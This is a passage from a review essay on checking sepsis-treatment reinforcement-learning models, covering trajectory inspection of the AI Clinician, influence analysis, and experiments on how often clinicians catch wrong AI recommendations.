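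*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, January 2026) presents a system with two such explanations. One is a set of attention weights, which indicate how strongly the reinforcement-learning network relies on each feature. But two other models can override that network when they predict with enough confidence that a patient needs fluid or a vasopressor, and the attention weights then come from a model that did not make the recommendation.

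The second explanation is a rationale that a language model writes from the patient's state, the chosen treatment and passages from a sepsis knowledge base. The model is not given the estimated values of the treatments or the recorded patients behind those estimates. It can therefore write a medically sound case for a vasopressor even if the policy chose it because of confounding. Kumar and colleagues print two sample rationales and call them clinically sound, but report no test with clinicians. The overall accuracy of 83% measures how often the system matched recorded treatments, so it is not evidence that the rationales are sound.

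Other systems from 2025 and 2026, including the one by Wu and colleagues, also use opaque patient models. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) simulates patients with five learned models and adds a language model for interpretability. A clinician can read the predicted next state of one patient and object if it looks wrong, but cannot see the general relationship that produced the prediction.

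Post-hoc methods can still find errors. For example, SHAP revealed that Prendin and colleagues' glucose network had the wrong sign for insulin. That case concerned a single prediction, and sequences of treatments are harder to explain. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, finds that SHAP and similar methods capture long-term dependencies poorly, and that few of the newer alternatives work well on noisy clinical data.

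*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) fits a readable model to the treatments that clinicians chose and derives a policy from it. The policy stays close to current practice, which makes off-policy evaluation more reliable. Clinicians can check whether they agree with the policy's rules, but unlike a patient model, the policy does not predict how each treatment affects the patient.

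### Merged patients, lost accuracy and missing records

Small, readable models can put very different patients into the same region. If half of the patients in a region have a lactate of 1 and half have 7, the clinician sees an average of 4, which describes none of them. Zhang and colleagues' splitting rule would not detect this if the mixture were the same under every treatment. A treatment could then help one half and harm the other while appearing to have no effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that clinicians can notice such mergers because the list of regions is short, but clinicians would need to see the spread of each feature as well as its average. Splitting the region solves the problem only if enough patients remain in each part.

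Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on the pneumonia data. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, both of which are hard to read. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees were practically equal at 0.783 and 0.784. But the additive model for this task had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

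These comparisons concern single predictions, and it is less clear how much accuracy a transition model loses when it is made readable. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well their 19 regions predict a patient's next state compared with a neural network. Reducing 123 features to 19 regions probably loses some accuracy. That loss may be acceptable, because a model that predicts the next state better does not necessarily estimate the effect of treatment better.

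The most serious objection is that a readable model omits the same unrecorded covariates as an opaque one. Reading the model helps when clinicians know something that the records don't show, as they did about asthma. They can also name a missing feature, which the analyst can add if it is in the database. But experts disagree about the choice between fluid and vasopressors, so a wrong relationship there may look reasonable. A clinician may find one patient's simulated course easier to judge than a table of averages, but she can still compare it only with the records and her own experience.

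## Choosing cases for clinicians to review

Many patient models are too large or too opaque for a clinician to read in full. She can still judge whether a model's predictions make sense for individual patients, but she has time to review only a few charts, so somebody has to choose which ones.

Single cases can also mislead. When Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, they showed one patient's blood pressure next to the doses their own version of the model recommended. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they did not believe in "proof-by-example", because every group of patients contains outliers. They also asked about the clinical context. This patient's mean arterial pressure had stayed at about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while doctors hardly raised the vasopressor, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. Both points are fair, so a reviewer needs the patient's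 full medical record and needs to know whether an oddity in one patient also appears in others.

### How trajectory inspection works

In 2020, Ji and colleagues proposed a procedure that provides both, which they call trajectory inspection:

1. Select patients for whom the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome.
2. Simulate several roll-outs for each patient and compare them with the actual course and the medical record.
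3. Turn each suspicion into a question about the whole dataset and answer it with counts.

They tried it on their reconstruction of the AI Clinician, which used 20,090 intensive-care admissions. To find aggressive recommendations, they looked for states in which doctors had given the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time, and found 15. Komorowski and colleagues had written that their system does not suggest treatments that doctors almost never gave, but the code only drops treatments used fewer than five times in a state. In a state that occurred 632 times, a treatment used six times passes that filter.

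To find surprisingly good predictions, Ji and colleagues simulated five roll-outs from each test patient's first state. They subtracted the patient's actual reward from the average reward of the roll-outs, then averaged the difference over all patients who started in the same state. If a patient died but survived in all five roll-outs, the difference is 200, the largest possible.

Some patients would have this difference even if the model were perfect. Suppose 90% of patients in a state survive, whichever policy doctors follow. All five roll-outs would end in survival 59% of the time, and 10% of real patients would die, so about 6% of patients would have the maximum difference by chance. A large difference is a good reason to review a patient's chart, but it is not yet evidence of an error.

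Oberst and Sontag used a similar rule on their simulated sepsis patients in 2019. They selected the 10% who had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the new policy. The patient with dangerously low glucose came from this group. The simulated alternative courses match the recorded one until the treatments differ, and after that they keep whatever can be inferred from the record about that patient's luck. If a different treatment only makes the recorded outcome more likely, the outcome stays the same. This ties the simulation more closely to the patient, but it requires an assumption about how chance works that can't be tested with any data. Ji and colleagues use ordinary roll-outs, which don't require this assumption.

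### A surgical patient who was already recovering

For the first case, Ji and colleagues chose one of the 15 states. Patients in this state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often chose 30 ml of fluid over 4 hours, just enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

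One of these patients had just had coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors started fluids and vasopressors about 8 hours into her stay, and signs of fluid in her lungs appeared in the radiology notes around hour 12. By hour 20, when the roll-outs begin, the doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments. She was soon awake and breathing without a ventilator, received diuretics to remove fluid, and went home on the fifth day after surgery. The policy would have restarted both treatments at hour 20, although extra fluid could have harmed her lungs.

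The roll-outs contained two other oddities. In two of the five, she left intensive care within 4 hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug at discharge. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and monitor them before they leave. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed in the step after the first dose. In one roll-out, it did not rise until about 8 hours after a much larger dose, although the real drug works within half an hour.

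Ji and colleagues do not identify the cause of this delay, but the 4-hour steps may explain it. If the average blood pressure in a step covers the same 4 hours as the dose, it already includes most of the rise, and the next step shows little change. Analysts can avoid this by pairing each treatment with measurements from the step before. However, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that this creates a different error for insulin. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 13:10 and raises the insulin at 13:20. If one step runs from 12:00 to 16:00, the insulin increase appears to respond to glucose measured before noon, and the high reading appears to follow the increase.

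In intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, this reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs in which a glucose reading and the insulin change after it fell within the same step. Frost and colleagues then trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes. With 4-hour steps, all three did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on data with 2-hour or 4-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals, regardless of how ill the patient was, so the loss in a real hospital could differ. The algorithms were model-free, but a transition model fitted to the same steps would be trained on the same reversed pairs.

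The missing feature in this woman's case was her surgery. After a bypass operation, patients may receive a vasopressor for a few hours to support their blood pressure and then recover quickly. A patient with septic shock on the same dose has much worse prospects. A model without the surgical context may attribute the surgical patients' good outcomes to the vasopressor. This bias is the opposite of the one in the hidden-severity example, where treated patients looked worse because they were sicker. Ji and colleagues name the surgical context as a possible hidden confounder but do not report refitting the model with it.

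### A patient with lung cancer predicted to survive

The second patient collapsed before he reached hospital, and doctors first suspected a heart problem. They ruled out a heart attack, and chest imaging showed a large amount of fluid around the right lung and a mass in its lower lobe, which turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. After doctors drained more than a litre of fluid, his condition improved rapidly, and from hour 44 they gradually reduced the vasopressors. The tumour remained, however, and twelve days after the end of the data window, the patient, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. He died soon afterwards.

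The patient survived in all five roll-outs. Two of them ended after 4 hours and another after 12, although the average intensive care stay is 3.3 days. The policy would have given him little fluid or vasopressor, neither of which could have cured his cancer.

The state contained no diagnosis of lung cancer. Ji and colleagues note that the AI Clinician's code also leaves out the Elixhauser index, a summary of a patient's other illnesses, although its paper lists it. Adding the index would help only partly, because a single score cannot show that a tumour is pressing on the heart and lungs. The doctors discovered the cancer during the stay, so a diagnosis code from the end of the stay would give the model information that nobody had at the start. Before the discovery, the cancer influenced their choices only through the signs it caused.

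His case also raises a question about the reward. Ji and colleagues point out that a doctor may already be trying to keep a patient comfortable while the algorithm still rewards only survival. The code's comfort-care filter would not have removed this patient, because he died long after the 24-hour limit.

### Why simulated stays ended too early

Both cases suggested that the model discharges patients too soon. To test this, Ji and colleagues ran roll-outs under the behaviour policy and compared their lengths with those of the training records. The training records' lengths formed a rough bell shape, though many records lasted the full 20 steps. Short stays were much more common in the roll-outs, and the number of stays fell steadily as length increased.

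The cause was a rule that Ji and colleagues call *censoring with terminal rewards*. The code cuts off every record after 20 steps (80 hours) and adds an artificial transition to the patient's 90-day outcome. A patient who is still critically ill at hour 80 and goes home three weeks later therefore appears to move straight from critical illness to survival.

Suppose 1,000 patients stay in one recorded state, and 2% of those remaining leave at each step. By the end of step 19, 319 have left. The code then ends the other 681 records at step 20. The data contain 1,000 endings in about 16,620 patient-steps, so a model that counts transitions estimates a 6% chance of leaving at every step.

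| Steps | Patients who have really left | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |
| 19 | 32% | 69% |

Comparing average lengths does not reveal this error, because simulated stays with a 6% chance of ending at each step last 16.6 steps on average, exactly as in the shortened records. Komorowski and colleagues had checked the average and found a close match, but Ji and colleagues warn that averages can hide such an error.

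There were already signs of this in the published standard deviations. Komorowski and colleagues give 3.75 steps for real patients and 0.23 for the roll-outs. The second figure appears to describe averages of 2,500 roll-outs each, so the standard deviation for single roll-outs would be 50 times larger, or about 11.5 steps. Simulated stays would then have varied about three times as much as the recorded ones.

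An analyst could leave the artificial transitions out of the count, which gives 2% again in the example, but the model would then lose the known outcomes of the longest stays. The convention was still in use in late 2025, when Sun and Tang also cut sepsis records at 80 hours and gave the reward for survival at discharge or at the end of the record. Their algorithm was model-free, so it had no simulated discharges to distort, but the outcome still depends on care after the last recorded treatment, which the algorithm has no information about.

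### Discharge on vasopressors

Of the 8,271 training courses that ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% ended on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of roll-outs with the same outcome. The shares ending on a large dose were 2.6% and 31.2%.

The 4-hour steps can explain why the training data contain any such discharges. The recorded dose is the highest in each step, so a patient who stops the drug in the first hour and leaves in the fourth still counts as discharged on it. The 20-step limit adds others: of the 1,714 survivors whose records the code cut short, 10.3% were on a vasopressor at that point. Counting them would raise the 4.9% to about 6% at most, so they explain little of the difference.

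These roll-outs followed the learned policy, which uses vasopressors more often than doctors do, so part of the rise from 4.9% to 52.8% comes from the policy rather than from errors in the transition model. Roll-outs under the behaviour policy would separate the two effects. But a policy that earns its reward by sending patients home on vasopressors is wrong in either case, and nothing in the model discouraged it.

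### Six survivors out of six

The recommendation for the surgical patient came from very few records. Six patients in her state had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who had received the common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. On the reward scale from −100 to +100, these results correspond to 100 and 84, so the recommended treatment looks better.

If the true survival rate were 92% under both treatments, all six patients in a group would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶). The algorithm also chooses the best of up to 25 treatments. If three rare treatments with that same survival rate were each given to six patients, at least one treatment would have no deaths 94% of the time.

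Pulling small samples towards the average would not be enough to change the ranking here. Adding ten imaginary patients with 92% survival lowers the estimate for the rare treatment from 100% to 95%, which still puts it first. A more cautious algorithm could compare the lowest survival rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. Using one-sided 95% limits, these are about 61% for the rare treatment (six out of six survived) and 88% for the common one (148 out of 161), so the algorithm would choose the common treatment.

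Ji and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had given it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their most common choice. That common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, including a large dose in 49. These states account for 26.2% of the training transitions. Small samples could plausibly explain the policy's preference for vasopressors, though the patients who received rare treatments may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

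### Records with too much influence on a policy's score

Another way to choose cases starts from the policy's estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the single recorded steps whose removal would change that value most:

influence of a step = |value without the step − value with it| / |value with it|

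They show experts the steps with an influence above 5%. Suppose an estimate is the average of ten similar steps, nine worth 50 and one worth −100. Removing the unusual step would raise the average from 35 to 50, a change of 43%, so its influence is 43%. With 99 ordinary steps instead of nine, its influence would be about 3%, and experts would not be shown it.

Repeating the whole evaluation with each step removed in turn would take too long, because a change in one state's value affects every state that leads to it. Gottesman and colleagues therefore derived exact formulas for a step's influence in two kinds of fitted Q-evaluation, one that averages over similar patients and one that uses linear regression. They also derived formulas for importance sampling, which measure the influence of a patient's whole course. The most influential courses differed among three versions of importance sampling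 applied to the same data, so a review for one method does not validate another.

If experts find a flagged step unrepresentative, the analyst can reject the estimate, remove the step and recalculate, or limit the conclusion to patients whose estimates do not depend on it. No expert is needed when an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, because the data then cannot support the estimate.

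The researchers first used a simulator of tumour growth. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped until month 30. In the recorded data, 30% of treatment choices were random.

| Simulated data | Flagged steps | Error in estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable response | None | Under 1% |
| Fewer patients, predictable response | A sequence ending where no similar records exist | 38% |
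| Somewhat variable response | Several typical responses | 8% |
| Highly variable response | Extreme outliers | 23% |

The method correctly separated the first two cases without help. In the last two, it only found the steps to review. Gottesman and colleagues say that a clinician would accept the typical responses and reject the outliers, but they don't report testing this.

They then studied MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure. They derived a policy from 346 intensive-care stays and evaluated it on another 346, which contained 6,863 steps. The policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar patient states, and the reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure. Six steps had an influence above 5%, and the paper describes an intensive-care doctor's assessment of two of them.

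In one case, blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated the patient. This step had an influence of 29%. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. The state used the lowest blood pressure since the previous decision, which made one faulty reading especially damaging. After the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, the step was no longer influential.

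In the other, consciousness and blood pressure fell suddenly, but treatment began only in the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the excess influence. This correction is more debatable, because treatment sometimes does start late. If reviewers move treatments to the time when a good doctor would have given them, they may erase real delays from the data. The loss of influence shows only that the estimate no longer depends on that step, not that the time stamp was wrong.

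### What each method misses

Several errors from the worked examples and the two studies show how differently the selection rules behave:

| Error | Rare aggressive treatment | Surprisingly good prediction | Influential step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden severity makes treatment look harmful | Missed | Selects mostly severe patients | Missed |
| Six survivors out of six | Found | Found only if such a patient did badly | Missed |
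| One faulty blood pressure reading | Usually missed | Found only by luck | Found |
| Artificial endings at step 20 | Visible in the roll-outs | Visible in the roll-outs | Missed |

In the hidden-severity example, the policy never treats anyone, and 80% of its roll-outs end in recovery. In the records, 265 of the 1,000 patients did not recover. Of those 265, 220 (83%) were severely ill, compared with half of all patients. A clinician who read the charts of 20 patients who did not recover would find about 17 severe cases, if the notes described how ill the patients looked. She would still have to check whether doctors had treated severe patients more often.

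The search for rare aggressive treatments would miss this error, because the policy recommends less treatment and doctors had left half of the patients untreated. This gap is serious because hidden severity tends to make policies recommend too little treatment. Also searching for surprisingly mild recommendations would help where doctors rarely withhold treatment.

Influence does not reveal the error because the error is spread over hundreds of patients. The estimated recovery rate of 80% is 15 percentage points too high, but removing one untreated patient changes it by at most 0.2 points. Removing one of the six survivors leaves five out of five, so that estimate stays at 100%. Influence identifies records that disagree with their neighbours, so it can miss a small group with identical outcomes.

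Trajectory inspection, by contrast, can miss a faulty reading that distorts a policy's score if the recommended treatment is common and the roll-outs look sensible. It also needs a transition model whose simulated states a clinician can interpret. A neural network such as medDreamer could work because it converts its latent states back into measurements. Influence analysis doesn't need a transition model, but its exact formulas do not cover neural networks.

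Both methods select from patients already in the records. Ren and Liao's audit, part of the AMIA conference session *Code Red on the Range* (planned for November 2026), instead uses artificial patients with altered lactate. These can expose a wrong response even when no recorded patient stands out, but they have no medical notes in which a clinician could discover surgery or cancer.

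## How often clinicians catch a wrong model

A reviewer who finds two faults in a model may have missed ten. The reviews of the hypotension model and the AI Clinician uncovered real oddities, but nobody knew how many errors there were to find. To measure detection, researchers have to decide in advance which items are wrong and then count how many of them clinicians reject. Studies of clinicians and AI mix three tasks that call for different skills:

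| Task | In the hidden-severity example | Evidence below |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one recommendation at the bedside | "Give this patient no treatment" | Experiments with advice known to be wrong |
| Judge a learned relationship at leisure | "Treatment lowers recovery by 13 points" | Two studies, both of models that predict death |
| Name a missing feature | "The model doesn't know how ill patients look" | Remarks that clinicians made in passing |

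### Extreme doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, and then read a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a much higher vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

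The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. The doctors did neither for about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

The 29% matters because most advice from a usable system would be safe. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, so about 59% of the ones doctors stopped were unsafe. If only one in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, 13% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. But some objections to safe advice may have been reasonable, since two doctors can prefer different doses without either being wrong.

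The 83% probably overstates how often doctors would catch an error caused by a gap in the records. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made detection too easy. In the hidden-severity example, the policy recommends no treatment, which doctors had chosen for half of the patients, so the advice would look ordinary. Doctors also disagree a great deal with each other. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which covers 19 of the same 38 doctors, first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean for that patient by an average of 217 ml per hour, so a recommendation that was wrong by 200 ml per hour would be hard to tell from a colleague's preference.

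After reading unsafe advice, the doctors also changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Those who changed their dose most tended to ask for a second opinion. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script to argue for the machine's recommendation up to three times. Two doctors, both junior, then accepted advice that they had first stopped.

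### Wrong advice that looks reasonable

Clinicians did much worse when the wrong recommendation was less extreme. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0). Each clinician made 5 choices alone, 8 with a correct recommendation and 4 with a wrong one. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

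| Recommendation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with the patient features behind it | 0.262 |

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' score significantly. Correct advice raised it, but that gain could be due to chance. Correct recommendations outnumbered wrong ones two to one, so the gain and the loss cancelled out, and the clinicians scored 0.356 overall with advice. Their confidence hardly changed between conditions, so they had little sense of having been misled.

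The scores measure agreement with five specialists, not patient outcomes. Even without advice, the clinicians' average score was below "fair", which suggests either that many chose badly or that competent prescribers disagree with the panel. Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was.

Experiments in diagnosis also suggest that clinicians often miss a model's errors, although this evidence is indirect because a diagnosis usually has a right answer that somebody can check later. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was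 wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a dermatology experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice.

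Experience seems to help more in diagnosis than in treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that a higher training level was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. In the simulated ward, however, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior doctors 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. How hard a recommendation is to check may matter more than experience. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more readily when its output is harder to verify. Clinicians can easily check an extreme dose against the chart, but not the influence of something that nobody recorded.

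Newer trials with language models give only limited evidence of how often clinicians catch errors. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of a model's responses, and the researchers concluded that supervising cardiologists usually identify them. But that figure leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists missed. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* cites an earlier trial in which a language model improved doctors' management decisions. Doctors could improve on average while still following some bad advice, as long as good advice helps more often than bad advice harms.

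### What explanations changed

Developers often add explanations hoping that doctors will use them to spot bad advice. The doctors in the simulated ward could read four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation: the most important features, the predicted change in mortality, the difference in value from other treatments, and similar patients from the training data. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 eye fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 19. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They may have recognised an extreme dose from the number alone.

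The 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues measured how much advice changes doctors' prescriptions, but did not label any of the advice as wrong. On a computer, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw no advice, the doses chosen by colleagues, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation explained by a list of the most important features. Compared with no advice, the AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by 90 ml per hour without the explanation and 85 ml per hour with it. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the advice more closely than others, so clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it helps.

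Explanations did no better with the real AI Clinician. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system from MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients, at moments chosen because the system disagreed with most doctors in the records. Clinicians who saw the system's recommendation made choices that matched it 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it. Showing which features mattered raised the system's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but clinicians agreed with it about as often.

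That explanation could hardly have helped clinicians notice a wrong treatment effect in the model, because it showed which features had placed the patient in one of the 750 states but not why a treatment had the highest value there. One participant asked why a low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, found no answer in the chart, and rejected the advice.

In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice with a list of features as an explanation had the lowest score of all. This is limited evidence against explanations, because wrong advice without any explanation scored 0.298 and the two confidence intervals overlap. In a non-medical experiment that Nagendran and colleagues cite, explanations made people follow advice more, and poor explanations did so as much as good ones. This evidence is stronger, though less direct.

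Only three of Sivaraman and colleagues' 24 participants simply accepted or rejected the system's recommendations. Seven ignored the system throughout, and two followed at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve adapted the recommendations, for example by giving the fluid now and postponing the vasopressor. A study that counts only full agreement would miss most of the system's influence on treatment decisions.

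### Reading a curve correctly and judging it

A clinician who reviews a model before anyone uses it has more time and can look at general patterns. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked 12 doctors at a German university hospital to review eight curves and heat maps from an additive model of deaths in intensive care. Caruana and colleagues used the same kind of model for pneumonia. Hegselmann and colleagues had deliberately included four plots that contradicted medical knowledge.

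The doctors first judged statements about each curve, for example whether a respiratory rate of 35 carried a lower predicted risk than one of 30. They got 83% of 360 answers right and typically felt certain they had understood. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about two-thirds of the time. Deciding which curves to leave out of the model was evidently harder, since they disagreed about which ones contradicted medical knowledge.

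Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used a larger set of relationships and hid the model's answers. They trained a model on 24,508 intensive-care patients, which produced 126 rules. Each rule described a group of patients, such as those under 74 with a low coma score and normal kidney function. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk of death compared with that of all patients, without seeing how many had died. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by actual mortality, and examined the 5% with the largest gap in each direction, which came to 12 rules:

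| Group of patients | Rules | Clinicians' estimate | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | Too high | Wrong coma scores in the data |
| Low coma score, slower heart rate | 3 | Too high | No specific cause given |
| Over about 74, otherwise fairly healthy | 2 | Too high | Clinicians overrated age |
| Good blood oxygen | 2 | Too low | Filled-in values hid who was on a ventilator |
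| High urea or bilirubin | 4 | Too low | Clinicians underrated these signs |

The coma scores were wrong because patients with a breathing tube cannot be assessed normally, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for them. Their mortality was 19%, compared with 28% for patients without a tube who had genuinely low scores. The oxygen rules were misleading because more than half of the patients had no measurement, and the researchers had filled in the average. The rules applied to values just above that average, so they mostly selected patients with a real measurement, about 60% of whom had a breathing tube. Mortality was 13% among those with a tube. Among patients with equally good oxygen and no tube, it was 4.6%, much as the clinicians had expected.

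The clinicians' ratings led to the discovery of two serious faults in widely used data. On half of the 12 rules where clinicians and data disagreed most, however, the clinicians seem to have been wrong. The study gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults lay behind the other 114 rules.

Both studies concern the risk of death, which clinicians can compare with what they have seen happen to similar patients. The effect of a treatment is harder to judge, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done without it. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues point out in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (2022) that few medical studies involve clinicians in inspecting a trained model.

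### Naming what the model lacks

The closest evidence on missing features comes from Sivaraman and colleagues' interviews. Without being asked, 11 of the 24 clinicians mentioned bedside checks that the system did not have. These included an ultrasound scan and raising the patient's legs, which helps show whether more fluid would help. Three clinicians noted that the patient's general appearance was also missing, and one asked, "How ill do they look?" This is the same information as the hidden severity in the worked example.

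This is encouraging, but 11 out of 24 is not a detection rate, because the researchers didn't ask the other 13, who might have given the same answers, and had no list of missing features to score answers against. The clinicians also named information they would want for the next decision. To identify a hidden confounder, a reviewer would have to judge whether that information had influenced the doctors in the records as well.

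Explanations can also mislead people who check them for missing features. One participant had assumed that a recommendation was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and noticed that the explanation chart did not include it. But the chart showed only the five strongest features, so the model could still have included central venous pressure.

In Gennatas and colleagues' study, the clinicians' ratings showed where to look for problems, but the researchers worked out what was missing. They had to identify patients with breathing tubes in a later version of the database and confirm the coding with the people who maintain it. Caruana and his colleague Sarah Tan had alerted them to the problem with filled-in oxygen values. A clinician at the bedside would know that a patient has a tube, but might not know how the database codes her coma score.

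### Accepting falsehoods and rejecting truths

A reviewer can accept a plausible relationship that is false or reject a surprising one that is true. Being stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Gennatas and colleagues showed this by removing rules from their model, starting with those on which clinicians and the data disagreed most. Removing the worst disagreements improved predictions on later patients, and on the original patients after the database had been recoded. But predictions got worse when they kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, because some of the surprising rules they had removed were useful.

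Clinicians who are sceptical of a model are not necessarily more skilled. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed its recommendations 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. They were also more confident, but greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower scores.

For sepsis, it is often impossible to tell which error a reviewer has made. Eight participants in Sivaraman and colleagues' study expected the system to follow the guidelines, which put fluid before vasopressors. One objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors". The researchers note some evidence that early vasopressors help, so this participant may have been rejecting a surprising truth. But Ji and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors was often based on a handful of patients. Checking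 advice against guidelines would flag it whether it was a real improvement or a small-sample error.

Using several reviewers doesn't remove the trade-off. If two doctors judged independently and performed like those in the simulated ward, the results would depend on how many objections it takes to stop a recommendation:

| Rule | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides | 83% | 29% |
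| Either of two doctors can stop it | 97% | 50% |
| Both doctors must object | 69% | 8% |

Reviewers are rarely independent, however, because they trained on the same textbooks and often in the same hospitals. Suppose all reviewers miss the same 10% of a model's errors, because those errors agree with a belief they share, and each reviewer misses 17% in total. Two reviewers would together miss about 10.5%, compared with 3% if they were independent. Adding more reviewers could never bring the figure below 10%.

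Clinicians may also share beliefs with the doctors who produced the data, because their experience is confounded in the same way as the records. Charts of past practice can strengthen such beliefs. Sivaraman and colleagues showed participants how often other doctors had chosen each treatment for similar patients, and one participant gave up a plan to restart vasopressors because so few doctors had done this. Three others worried that the chart would steer novices towards common mistakes. The chart was based on the choices of the same doctors whose records had trained the model, so it could not be an independent check.

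## A validation procedure for researchers and clinicians

Reviewers can make mistakes, so a validation procedure has to record their expectations before they see any results, measure how many errors they catch, and test their objections on data. In the abstract of a talk, Harvard computer scientist Doshi-Velez argues that models should be designed for expert validation from the start, because statistics alone cannot identify many kinds of problems.

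In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the step on a clinical model or simulator, and "inferred" means the step follows from errors and experiments described in earlier sections.

| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Clinicians list what drives each treatment choice, and researchers mark what the data lack | Inferred |
| 2. Predict | Clinicians write down expected treatment effects and unsafe actions | Tested for risks of death and unsafe actions, inferred for treatment effects |
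| 3. Fit | Researchers fit the model several times and run statistical checks | Tested |
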